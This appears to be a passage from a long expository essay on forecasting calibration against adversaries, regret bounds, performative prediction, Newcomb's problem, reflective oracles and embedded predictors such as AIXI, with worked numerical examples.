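*Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) proved that no deterministic forecasting method stays calibrated on every sequence. Philip Dawid gave a simpler proof the same year. *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (V'yugin, 2008) writes Dawid's proof as a rule for the opponent, who makes it rain if the forecast is below 0.5 and keeps it dry otherwise. It then rains on every day with a low forecast and on no day with a high one. Each forecast is off by at least 0.5, so *K* never falls below 0.5.

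If the forecaster is a computer program, the resulting weather is computable too. The weather is built to defeat only that forecaster, and another program could predict it perfectly by running a copy of the forecaster and applying the rule. Keeping the forecast secret doesn't help the forecaster, because an opponent who knows its method can calculate the forecast.

### Hiding the forecast behind a coin toss

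Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster can use a randomised method that is almost certain to become calibrated on every sequence, even if the opponent knows the method and remembers all past forecasts. The result requires the opponent to choose each day's weather before seeing that day's forecast. It took seven years to be published, partly because several journals rejected it on the grounds that it "cannot be true".

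*Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) gives a short proof. If the opponent had to reveal in advance how it would choose the weather, including any coin tosses, the forecaster could announce the resulting probability of rain, rounded to one of *N* evenly spaced values. Rounding adds at most 1/(2*N*) to the calibration error, and chance variation adds at most ½√(*N*/*T*) on average over *T* days. With 10 values and 1,000 days, each part is at most 0.05, so the expected error is at most 0.1. The game is finite and both sides may randomise, so von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that the forecaster can guarantee the same bound without the advance information. *N*³ days are therefore enough for an expected error of at most 1/*N*, which means a million days for an error of 0.01.

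Hart's proof shows that a method exists but doesn't construct one. He recommends the construction in Foster and Hart's *Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (2022), which hedges between neighbouring forecasts. The forecaster uses only multiples of 10% and keeps a running surplus for each, which is the number of rainy days that got that forecast minus the number predicted. The surplus for 0% can't be negative and the surplus for 100% can't be positive, so either some forecast has a surplus of zero, or a forecast with a positive surplus is directly below one with a negative surplus.

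Suppose 40% has a surplus of 3 and 50% has a surplus of −1. The forecaster announces 40% with probability ¼ and 50% with probability ¾, in inverse proportion to the sizes of the surpluses. The squares of the surpluses add up to 10. Their expected total is 10.43 after a rainy day and 10.38 after a dry one, so the opponent gains almost nothing by choosing between them. If the opponent had known that the forecast would be 40%, it could have chosen rain and raised the total to 13.96. If the forecaster does this every day, the surpluses stay small compared with the number of days, apart from an error that shrinks as the grid gets finer.

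That remaining error is unavoidable. V'yugin proved that if the possible forecasts are at least Δ apart, an opponent who knows the probability of each forecast being drawn that day, but not which one is drawn, can keep the average error for high or low forecasts at 0.25Δ or more in the long run. If the forecasts are multiples of 10%, that error is at least 0.025.

Mathematicians do not yet know how fast the error can fall. Under the original method, the total error, *TK*, grows no faster than *T*^0.667. Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration*, lowered the exponent to 0.663. According to *Efficient Sequential Calibration* (2026), an opponent can force an exponent of at least 0.544. The exponent for forecasting a fair coin is 0.5, so an opponent can make the total error grow at least slightly faster than chance does.

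The harm from Dawid's rule depends on how the agent uses the forecasts. Suppose a deterministic forecaster alternates between 0.499 and 0.501. The rule then alternates between rain and dry weather, and *K* is about one half. But moving every forecast by 0.001, to exactly one half, would make them perfectly calibrated. The smallest total change that achieves this is called the calibration distance. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (2026) describes a deterministic method that keeps this distance below 2√*T* + 1 on every sequence, so the average change over a million days is at most about 0.002. Such forecasts are as good as one half for an agent deciding whether to carry an umbrella, but an agent that bets on rain whenever the forecast exceeds one half loses every time.

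### Almost as good as the best adviser

Betting requires a different guarantee, one about the agent's *regret*, which is its total loss minus the loss of the best fixed alternative in hindsight. Suppose *N* advisers each name a colour before every spin. The agent starts each adviser with a weight of 1 and multiplies that weight by e^(−η) whenever the adviser is wrong. On each spin it picks one adviser at random, with probability proportional to weight, and follows that adviser.

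Let *L* be the agent's expected number of mistakes in *T* spins and *L*\* the number made by the best adviser. The total weight starts at *N* and can't fall below the best adviser's weight, e^(−η*L*\*). On a spin where the agent errs with probability ℓ, the total weight is multiplied by at most e^(−ηℓ + η²/8). Combining these facts gives

*L* − *L*\* ≤ (ln *N*)/η + η*T*/8,

and the best choice of η makes the right-hand side √(*T* ln *N*/2).

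With two advisers, one who always says "red" and one who always says "black", the regret over 10,000 spins is at most 59. One of them must be right at least half the time, so the agent expects at most 5,059 mistakes, whatever the operator does. An operator who can anticipate a deterministic bettor can make that bettor wrong on all 10,000 spins. With a thousand advisers the regret is at most 186, so the agent can add many advisers who look for patterns with only a small increase in the bound. These bounds again require that the operator not see the agent's random draw in time to use it.

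Even this approach fails on some tasks. In one, a learner sees a number between 0 and 1 and must say whether it lies above or below an unknown threshold. An opponent can always present the number halfway between the largest known to be below the threshold and the smallest known to be above it, and declare the learner's answer wrong. If the learner randomises, the opponent can still make it wrong half of the time indefinitely. After *n* rounds, the opponent must choose the number to a precision of about 2⁻ⁿ, as with the nudges to the doubling map.

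Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2021), in *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries*, take away that precision. Their opponent knows the learner's method and sees all previous rounds, but must draw each number from a density no more than 1/σ times as high as a uniform one. *Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification* (2025) also defines the limit as a condition on the density given the history. If σ is 0.01, a number lands in a given interval of length 2⁻²⁰ with probability less than one in 10,000, so the opponent can seldom hit the gap where the learner is still unsure. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that the regret is then at most about √(*T* ln(*T*/σ)), which is a vanishing share of the *T* rounds as *T* grows.

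This limit on the density's height is the closest formal condition to conditional smoothness, but it isn't strong enough for roulette. A density confined to the red bands is only twice as high as a flat one, so it meets the limit with σ = ½, yet red comes up every time. The limit is enough for finding a threshold, but the roulette odds also require the density to be nearly level across neighbouring bands.

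### Calibrated without knowing anything

A forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can be sure of becoming calibrated by correcting past errors, so such calibration is no evidence that the weather is random. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) gives a simple example. A forecaster says 0 on the first day and afterwards repeats the previous day's outcome, 1 for rain and 0 for none. The sum of the forecasts never differs from the number of rainy days by more than 1, even if an opponent sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. This satisfies Höltgen's definition of calibration almost perfectly, yet every forecast is wrong if rainy and dry days alternate, starting with rain.

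Checking each forecast value separately is a stricter test, but it still doesn't distinguish knowledge from ignorance. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, compare three forecasters for weather that alternates between dry and rainy:

| Forecasts | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 every day | Yes | 0.25 |
| 0, 1, 0, 1, … | Yes | 0 |
| 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, … | No | 0.01 |

The uncalibrated forecaster clearly knows more than the one who always says 0.5, and has a much better Brier score.

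The economist Alvaro Sandroni proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can pass stricter tests too, as long as they give a verdict after a finite number of days. If such a test has at least a 1 − ε chance of passing a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, some randomised method has at least the same chance of passing it on every sequence. But the method may require enormous computing power. Lance Fortnow and Vohra constructed a quick test that an ignorant forecaster can pass only by factoring large numbers, which nobody knows how to do efficiently. Some tests that compare forecasters with each other also escape the theorem, because they can identify an informed forecaster competing with an uninformed one.

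A good forecasting record is informative only if the method could have failed. Suppose someone studies a wheel's paint and friction, announces before the first spin that red has a probability of one half, and never changes that forecast. If the operator favoured red, the results would soon show that the forecast was wrong. If red comes up half of the time, that supports the claim that the wheel's speeds have a smooth distribution. A method that adjusts its forecasts to cancel its own errors would have had a good record with any operator. Neither record shows that the wheel is indeterministic, and neither rules out an operator who responds to the bets.

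### What protection costs when nobody is attacking

The umbrella problem from an earlier section gives a way to compare remedies. Carrying an umbrella on a dry day costs 1, and being caught in the rain without one costs 3. These are the expected costs over 100 days:

| Policy | Rain on 5 days, no opponent | Opponent knows the policy but not the day's draw | Opponent sees each decision |
|---|---|---|---|
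| Trust a 5% chance of rain and never carry it | 15 | 300 | 300 |
| Plan for the worst and always carry it | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| Carry it on a random three quarters of days | 75 | 75 | 150 |

*Private randomness* gives the best guarantee against an opponent who can't see the draw. Carrying the umbrella with probability ¾ makes the expected loss the same in rain and dry weather, so the opponent's choice of weather doesn't matter. At the wheel, a player can toss a coin to choose a colour after the croupier releases the wheel. This has the same effect as moving the pointer at random, and it wins half of even-money bets. A draw from a generator seeded from the clock may not be private.

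Private randomness has a drawback, which is that it ignores useful patterns. If a wheel lands on red 75% of the time and nobody is responding to the bets, the coin-tosser wins about 5,000 of 10,000 bets, while always backing red would win 7,500. The method with weighted advisers recovers most of the difference, and its expected total is at least 7,441 wins.

*Worst-case planning* picks the action whose worst possible result is least bad. It is the best of the three policies when the opponent sees each decision, and it doesn't depend on keeping anything secret. Without an opponent it can be very wasteful, as the cost of 95 instead of 15 shows. Haghtalab and colleagues give the example of the simplex method, a standard way of solving large planning problems, which takes exponentially long on specially constructed inputs but is fast in practice. Someone who judged it only by its worst case would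 reject a very useful algorithm.

An agent can use a *set of probabilities* as a compromise between trusting a single probability and preparing for the worst possible outcome. The agent lists all the probabilities it considers possible, works out each action's expected result under the least favourable of them, and picks the action for which that result is best. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler formalized this rule in 1989. If the agent thinks the probability of rain lies between 0 and 20%, its expected loss is at most 0.6 a day without an umbrella and up to 1 with one, so it leaves the umbrella at home. With rain on 5 days it loses 15, the same as if it had trusted the single probability, because the range is too narrow to change its decision. If the range extends to 40%, the expected loss without an umbrella could reach 1.2 a day, so the agent always carries the umbrella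 and loses 95.

The limits of the opponent's control can determine how wide the range of probabilities should be. An operator whose hand errs by half a band can move the probability of red anywhere between 31% and 69%. Suppose a casino offers 3 to 2 on red, a bet worth taking if the probability of red is above 40%. A player who fears this operator should refuse, because it could be as low as 31%, but on an honest wheel refusing means giving up an average gain of 25 cents per dollar bet. If the operator's hand errs by a whole band, the range shrinks to between 49.5% and 50.5%, and the player can safely accept.

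## What happens when the environment depends on the agent's own prediction?

A navigation app shows drivers the probability that a certain road will be jammed. Drivers avoid the road when the probability is high, so it stays clear, and take it when the probability is low, so it jams. The app's forecasts do as poorly as if an opponent controlled the traffic, even though no driver is trying to make them wrong.

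Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In their example, a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) counts adversarial attacks as a special case, since an attacker also responds to the model, but in general the response need not be hostile or even intended.

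### Consistent forecasts can be bad ones

Let *F*(*p*) be the probability that an event occurs after a forecaster announces the probability *p*. For a roulette wheel, *F* is constant because the wheel stops in the same place whatever anyone announces. A forecast *p* is self-consistent if *F*(*p*) = *p*, which means it is still correct after it is announced.

Suppose *F*(*p*) = 0.1 + 0.8*p*. Solving *F*(*p*) = *p* gives one half, the only self-consistent forecast. A forecaster can find it without knowing the formula, by repeatedly replacing the forecast with the frequency it produced. Starting from 0.9, the forecast moves to 0.82, then 0.756, and its distance from one half shrinks by a fifth each time. Perdomo and colleagues call this retraining, and prove that it converges if the environment responds weakly enough to the model and the measure of error is suitably smooth and curved. Otherwise,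 it can fail. If *F*(*p*) = 1 − *p*, one half is again the only self-consistent forecast, but a forecaster who starts at 0.9 will alternate between 0.9 and 0.1 forever.

Self-consistency is less desirable than it sounds. These are the results of different announcements when *F*(*p*) = 0.1 + 0.8*p*:

| Announced probability | Frequency of the event | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
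| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.196 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.196 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The one correct forecast has the largest error. A forecast of 0 has a smaller error because announcing it makes the event rare, and rare events are easy to predict. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that this can happen even to a forecaster who uses information about each case. The forecasts can match the outcomes perfectly in every group of cases and still have at least as large an error as any alternative forecasts would have had on the outcomes those alternatives produced.

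Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two goals. A model is performatively stable if no other model has lower error on the data that result from using it. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest possible error when each model is scored on the data that result from using that model. In one version of their example, a coin lands heads with probability 0.6 + 0.2*p*, where *p* is the forecast probability of heads. The stable forecast is 75%, which matches the resulting probability. The optimal forecast is 83%, although the coin then lands heads only 77% of the time. An agent rewarded for accuracy can thus gain by making the world more predictable, even when this makes its forecasts less well calibrated.

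A record of self-consistent forecasts doesn't show whether the forecasts influenced the outcomes. If a forecaster always announces one half in the first example, the event occurs half of the time, as it would if a fair coin decided it. Perdomo makes this point more generally. To detect the influence, the forecaster has to vary the announcement and see whether the frequency changes, as it does in the table.

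There can also be several self-consistent forecasts. Suppose a bank will fail if and only if a well-known analyst puts the probability of its failure above one half, because such a forecast would make depositors rush to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 0 and 1 are then both self-consistent. The analyst's choice between them determines whether the bank survives, and calibration gives no reason to prefer either.

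### When no forecast is right

Now suppose the road jams exactly when the app announces a probability below one half. No announcement is self-consistent, because the probability of a jam is 1 after any announcement below one half and 0 after any other. The same rule made every deterministic weather forecaster fail in the previous section, but here it results from ordinary drivers avoiding a predicted jam.

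The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that such effects make accurate public forecasts of the economy impossible in general. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, answered that a self-consistent forecast exists whenever the response is continuous. When the forecast is a single probability *p*, this follows because *F*(*p*) − *p* is at least 0 at *p* = 0 and at most 0 at *p* = 1, so if *F* is continuous, the difference must be 0 for some *p* from 0 to 1. The argument doesn't apply to the road example because *F* jumps from 1 to 0 at one half.

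Noise can remove the jump. If the drivers hear the forecast over a bad radio connection that adds a normally distributed error, *F* falls smoothly from nearly 1 to nearly 0. A forecast of one half is then self-consistent, because the drivers are equally likely to hear a number above or below one half.

The app could also randomise, announcing 0.49 or 0.51 depending on a coin toss. If the drivers decide before they see the number, they can't respond to it, and the weather forecaster's guarantee from the previous section applies. If they see it first, the road jams every time the app announces 0.49 and never when it announces 0.51. The forecasts average one half and the road jams half the time, but each forecast is badly wrong. Only a test that separates 0.49 from 0.51 would reveal the problem.

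Perdomo uses this loophole to prove a more general result. A test gives each case a weight, which may depend on the forecast, and its error is the weighted average gap between forecast and outcome. For any finite list of tests whose weights vary continuously with the forecast, a program can find a randomised forecasting rule with an error near zero on every test, however abruptly the outcomes respond to the forecasts. The program makes forecasts for *n* rounds, correcting for its past errors as it goes, and stores the rule it used in each round. For each new case, it picks one of the stored rules at random. With ten tests and a million rounds, there is at least a 99% chance that every error is below 0.014. An ordinary computer can do this, since the work grows roughly as *n*² times the number of tests.

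This guarantee is useful to a traffic planner who would treat forecasts of 0.49 and 0.51 alike, but not to a driver who takes the road whenever the forecast probability of a jam is below one half and gets stuck in a jam every time.

### A box that flashes the other light

Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box with a green light and a red one. If someone feeds it the prediction that it will flash green, it flashes red, and vice versa. Anyone who can write a program that swaps 0 and 1 can build one. In 1965, the philosopher Michael Scriven used this kind of contrary behaviour to argue that human behaviour is essentially unpredictable.

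The box seems to threaten determinism. Laplace's all-knowing intelligence should be able to predict which light will flash. But if it has to feed its prediction to the box, the prediction will be wrong.

This doesn't contradict determinism, which doesn't imply that a part of the universe can correctly announce the future to a machine that acts on the announcement. Suppose the predictor is a computer that prints "green" if it can't find a correct answer. The state of the universe then determines that the computer will print "green" and that the box will flash red. An observer who keeps quiet can work out both events in advance. The computer may be able to work them out too, but any prediction it prints will still be false.

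Ismael gives two reasons why determinism does not guarantee a perfect predictor inside the universe. First, only the *total* state fixes the future, and local observation cannot show that nothing has been left out. To be certain what will happen here in one minute, a predictor would need to know about everything within 18 million kilometres, but relativity implies that a signal from the edge of that region takes at least the whole minute to arrive. Second, the prediction is itself one of the causes of the event. The second reason matters more for a box on a table, because nothing millions of kilometres away is likely to affect which light flashes, and a predictor that knew about all of it would still fail. More computing power wouldn't help either, as long as the predictor has to announce its answer first.

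Announcing a probability helps only a little. Suppose the box flashes green exactly when the announced probability of green is below one half. The squared error is then at least 0.25 for any announcement, and it equals 0.25 when the forecaster announces one half. One half is therefore the best forecast for someone whose announcement is the box's input, while an observer who sees that announcement can predict the light with certainty. The best forecast is one half because of the forecaster's position, not because the box is random.

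### Changing the outcome without changing the odds

Every announcement disturbs the world slightly, if only by moving some air, and a chaotic system magnifies small disturbances. But a disturbance can change what happens without changing the probabilities, so forecasts of chaotic systems usually don't invalidate themselves.

The doubling map from the earlier sections shows why. A forecaster predicts the 40th reading, which is the 40th binary digit of a uniformly chosen starting number. Suppose that announcing "1" adds a billionth to the starting number (dropping the whole-number part if the sum passes 1), while announcing "0" adds nothing. After 39 doublings, the billionth has grown enough to change the 40th reading for about 49% of starting numbers. But adding a constant in this way leaves the distribution of starting numbers uniform. If the forecaster has no information about the starting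 number, the reading is a 1 with probability one half after either announcement.

In the same way, broadcasting a weather forecast might eventually change which days are rainy, but the sound waves would not make rain more common after forecasts of rain. The stated probabilities therefore remain right unless different announcements lead to different *distributions* of outcomes, as in the road example. The previous section's condition requires the density of starting states to stay smooth given the forecast, and an accidental nudge keeps it smooth.

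Ismael notes that a prediction has a negligible effect on the tides in New Zealand but can be very disruptive in social life, where people react to what others expect of them. People understand a forecast and respond to its content, so their response can be correlated with the predicted event, unlike the effect of a puff of air.

### A million dollars for being predictable

An environment can also depend on what an agent is going to do, even if the agent announces nothing. The best-known case is a puzzle by the physicist William Newcomb, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent can take both an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box containing either $1 million or nothing, or it can take only the closed box. A predictor has already studied the agent and put the million in the closed box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone. The predictor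 is correct for 99% of the agents who take both boxes and 99% of those who take only the closed one.

Suppose an agent has records of many earlier games. Half of the players took both boxes, and the closed box was full half of the time. A simple stochastic model would treat the closed box as a coin toss that has nothing to do with the agent's choice:

| Choice | Average winnings according to the model | Actual average winnings |
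|---|---|---|
| Both boxes | $501,000 | $11,000 |
| Closed box only | $500,000 | $990,000 |

The model's probability of one half is calibrated over all the games, since the box is full in half of them. But the box is full for 99% of the players who take it alone and for 1% of those who take both boxes. The casino's model of roulette failed in the same way against gamblers who timed the ball.

Treating the box's contents as independent of the choice is a factual mistake, and neither of the two main theories of rational choice requires it. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that one would be most pleased to learn one had taken. Taking only the closed box is evidence that it contains a million, so the theory recommends that choice, and would do so for any predictor that is right more than 50.05% of the time.

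Causal decision theory judges an action by its effects. The closed box already either contains the million or doesn't, so taking the open box as well adds 1,000 dollars either way. A causal theorist who is set on taking both boxes expects the closed one to be empty. They expect to win 11,000 dollars on average and calculate that leaving the open box would reduce this to 10,000. The forecast of 11,000 is accurate, so the dispute is about how to act on a correct prediction.

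Evidential theorists point out that people who take one box end up much richer, and that causal theorists know this. Causal theorists reply that the predictor rewards a certain kind of person, and that the reward is already settled when the person chooses. A friend who could see inside the closed box would advise taking both boxes, whatever it contained. Causal theorists also offer a counterexample in which smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both lung cancer and a desire to smoke. Refusing a cigarette might be evidence that one lacks the gene, but it wouldn't change one's genes, so refusing for that reason seems silly. Some evidential theorists answer that people who already know how much they want to smoke learn nothing more about their genes from the choice.

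Both sides can agree that an agent able to commit itself before the predictor examines it should commit to taking one box, because the commitment then *causes* the predictor to put the million there. The theories differ only when it is too late to make that commitment.

Copies of an agent raise the same issue without any special predictor. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser et al., 2025) discusses two identical AI agents that play a prisoner's dilemma against each other. Suppose each gets 3 dollars if both cooperate and 1 dollar if both defect, and if only one defects, it gets 5 dollars and the other gets nothing. An agent that models its copy as an independent coin toss will conclude that defecting always pays better. But if both run the same deterministic program on the same input, they make the same choice, so either both get 3 dollars or both get 1 dollar.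 Meulemans and colleagues side with evidential decision theory and conclude that cooperating is rational, though a causal decision theorist can accept the same facts about the copies and still defect.

### When the predictor can copy the coin

Private randomness was the best protection against an opponent in the previous section, and it can defeat some predictors too. Suppose an agent takes only the closed box with probability 51% and both boxes with probability 49%, using a coin that nobody can foresee. A predictor that simply picks the likelier choice will fill the box every time. The agent then wins 1,000,490 dollars on average, and the predictor is right only 51% of the time. (Versions of the puzzle often rule this out by adding that the predictor leaves the box empty if it expects the agent to randomise.)

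But a computer program usually gets its random numbers from a pseudorandom generator. A predictor that has the program and the seed can run the generator and compute each draw in advance. The closed box is then full in exactly the 51% of games in which the agent takes it alone, and the average winnings fall to 510,490 dollars. An agent that always took only the closed box would get 1,000,000 dollars from the same predictor.

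To solve this problem, the agent would need a source of randomness that the predictor cannot access, such as a physical measurement made after the prediction. A stronger generator or a longer seed would not help, because the argument for treating generated numbers as random assumes that the observer doesn't know the seed. A predictor that knows the seed can reproduce the numbers with no more computing time than the agent needs to generate them.

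Two agents cannot both predict each other by running each other's code. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) illustrates this with Matching Pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Two programs can contain each other's source code, but if each tries to predict the other by running it, every run starts another run and neither program finishes. Unlimited speed would not help, because for any pair of definite choices one player loses, and that player would have chosen differently after predicting the other correctly.

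### Betting on a statement about the bet

An earlier section described logical inductors, which are markets whose prices no efficient trader can exploit without limit. These markets also price statements about their own prices. *Logical Induction* (2016) considers a statement for each day *n* that amounts to "today's price of this statement is below *p*". Suppose *p* is 0.8. If the price is 0.6, the statement is true and the price should have been near 1. If the price is 0.9, the statement is false and the price should have been near 0.

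The price provably approaches *p* as *n* grows. If it repeatedly fell clearly below *p*, a trader could buy shares on those days and always receive the full payment, because the low price makes the statement true. If it repeatedly rose clearly above *p*, a trader could profit by selling. Neither strategy works when the price is very close to *p*, because traders must vary their purchases continuously with the price, so they cannot react fully to tiny differences.

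*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) compares this to a friend with a brain scanner. The friend asks how confident you are in the claim that your confidence in this very claim will be below 80% at ten o'clock tomorrow. The sensible response is to hold a confidence so close to 80% that you can't tell which side of 80% the scanner will show, and to think it about 80% likely that the reading will be below. This makes sense if the scanner is slightly inaccurate. If its errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, a confidence of 79.92% is self-consistent, because the scanner then reads below 80% about 79.92% of the time. The noise restores a solution, as it did for the drivers.

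An ordinary program can carry out logical induction, though impractically slowly, and the known bounds on how long its probabilities take to converge are poor. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* also warns that logical induction isn't a method of making decisions, and that it is unclear whether logical inductors have good beliefs about what would follow if something false were true. An agent facing Newcomb's problem needs such beliefs to compare the choice it makes with the one it doesn't.

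### An oracle that may toss a coin

Fallenstein and colleagues instead give up ordinary computation and use an oracle, an imaginary device that answers a program's questions in a single step. Their oracle answers questions of the form "Is the probability that program *M* outputs 1 greater than *p*?", where *M* may consult the same oracle. The oracle is *reflective* if it always answers yes when the probability is above *p* and no when it is below. When the probability equals *p*, it may answer at random.

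That exception avoids the paradox. Consider a program that queries the oracle about whether the program's probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would never output 1, and if it always answered no, the program would always output 1, so both answers would be wrong. Suppose the oracle answers yes with probability *t*. The program then outputs 1 with probability 1 − *t*. The oracle may randomise only if this equals one half, so *t* must be one half. If the threshold were 0.8, *t* would have to be 0.2, and the program would output 1 with probability 0.8, which is also where the logical inductor's price settles.

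Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a reflective oracle exists for all such programs at once. They then use it to build agents that follow causal decision theory. To choose between actions 0 and 1, whose expected benefits are *u*₀ and *u*₁ on a scale from 0 to 1, an agent describes a program that outputs 1 with probability

(*u*₁ − *u*₀ + 1)/2

and asks the oracle whether this is greater than one half. The answer is yes if action 1 is better and no if action 0 is better. The program may refer to other agents that are consulting the oracle about the first agent, and there is no endless loop because nobody has to run anybody else. The players always end up in a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own. In Matching Pennies, each plays heads with probability one half.

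The oracle's draws are assumed to be independent and private, which is a strong assumption. An opponent can learn the probability of heads from the oracle, but not the result of the next toss. Reflective oracles therefore solve the problem of two agents that model each other, but only by assuming that no predictor can copy the agent's random number generator.

No ordinary program can answer every question that a reflective oracle can. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses an oracle that is *limit-computable*, which means that a program can produce a series of guesses that approaches the right answer, but there is no way to tell from the guesses how close they are. Wyeth and colleagues use it to solve a problem that the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer raised in 1993. Players who learn about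 each other need beliefs that give some probability to what the others actually do, even though the others are learning too. Wyeth and colleagues construct a class of strategies that includes every computable strategy and also the best responses to beliefs about the class itself. Players who start with suitable beliefs over this class come close to a Nash equilibrium in a repeated game whose rules they know. If they don't know the rules, they can still do so by occasionally picking one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, and acting for a while as if it were true.

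### Predictors that belong to the world they predict

Much of this work tries to repair AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI considers every environment that a program could produce, gives more weight to shorter programs, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. But no program can compute AIXI, so its hypotheses don't include an environment that contains AIXI or another agent like it, as *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) favours giving AIXI's hypotheses access to a reflective oracle, partly because the resulting agent is limit-computable, and no one has shown this for AIXI.

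Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, studies the predictor at the centre of such an agent. The predictor combines the forecasts of all programs that can consult the oracle, again giving more weight to shorter ones. It is itself one of those programs, so other hypotheses can use its forecasts. Kusum proves that if any rule describable in *K* bits revises the predictor's probabilities, encoding the data with the revised probabilities saves at most *K* bits plus a constant over the whole infinite sequence.

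A form of calibration follows for every sequence, including sequences that respond to the forecasts. Suppose an event kept occurring 80% of the time when the predictor gave it a probability of about 70%. A rule that raised those forecasts to 80% would save about 0.037 bits per forecast. With a limit of 100 bits on the total saving, the error could persist for only about 2,700 forecasts. Such rules have to vary continuously with the forecast, because no program can decide from approximations whether a number is exactly one half. Perdomo's tests have the same restriction.

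An environment could ask the oracle whether this predictor's probability of a 1 is above one half, and then output the less likely digit. Since this environment is a program with access to the oracle, it is among the predictor's hypotheses, and the predictor is almost certain to converge on the environment's true probabilities. But whenever the forecast differs from one half, the true probability is 0 or 1, and the forecast is wrong by more than one half. So the forecast must eventually settle on exactly one half, while the oracle's answers approach the tosses of a fair coin. Unlike the road that jammed whenever the app announced less than one half, this environment has a solution, but only because the oracle can randomise when the forecast is exactly one half.

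Kusum's predictor can also learn part of a pattern without modelling the rest. If every second digit repeats the one before it, the predictor learns to forecast those digits correctly, even if no program could produce the others. The usual form of universal prediction, which lacks the oracle, can fail to learn this rule.

Meulemans and colleagues extend the theory from predictors to agents. AIXI predicts only how the environment will respond to its actions, but their agents also predict their own actions, by considering "universes" that include the agent. Since shorter programs get more weight, a universe that uses one program for two agents starts out more probable than one that uses two unrelated programs of similar length. The agent's own choices are then evidence about what similar agents will do, which is why it can cooperate with its copy. Fallenstein and colleagues' agents would defect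 in the same game, because defecting is the only Nash equilibrium. So an oracle that makes mutual prediction consistent does not settle the dispute between causal and evidential decision theory.

Meulemans and colleagues also propose another oracle, which answers queries only about the universal predictor's own probabilities. Programs may compute for any length of time, but before producing each digit they must fix a limit on the number of queries they will make. Unlike reflective oracles, this oracle does not assign arbitrary probabilities to the output of programs that never finish. However, agents using it can plan only a fixed number of steps ahead.

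If the true universe is among the hypotheses, predictions made with either oracle become accurate for the history that unfolds, but they may stay wrong about actions the agent never takes. For example, if an agent starts out convinced that its copy would defect even if the agent cooperated, it will always defect. Its copy will do the same, and nothing the agent observes will correct the belief.
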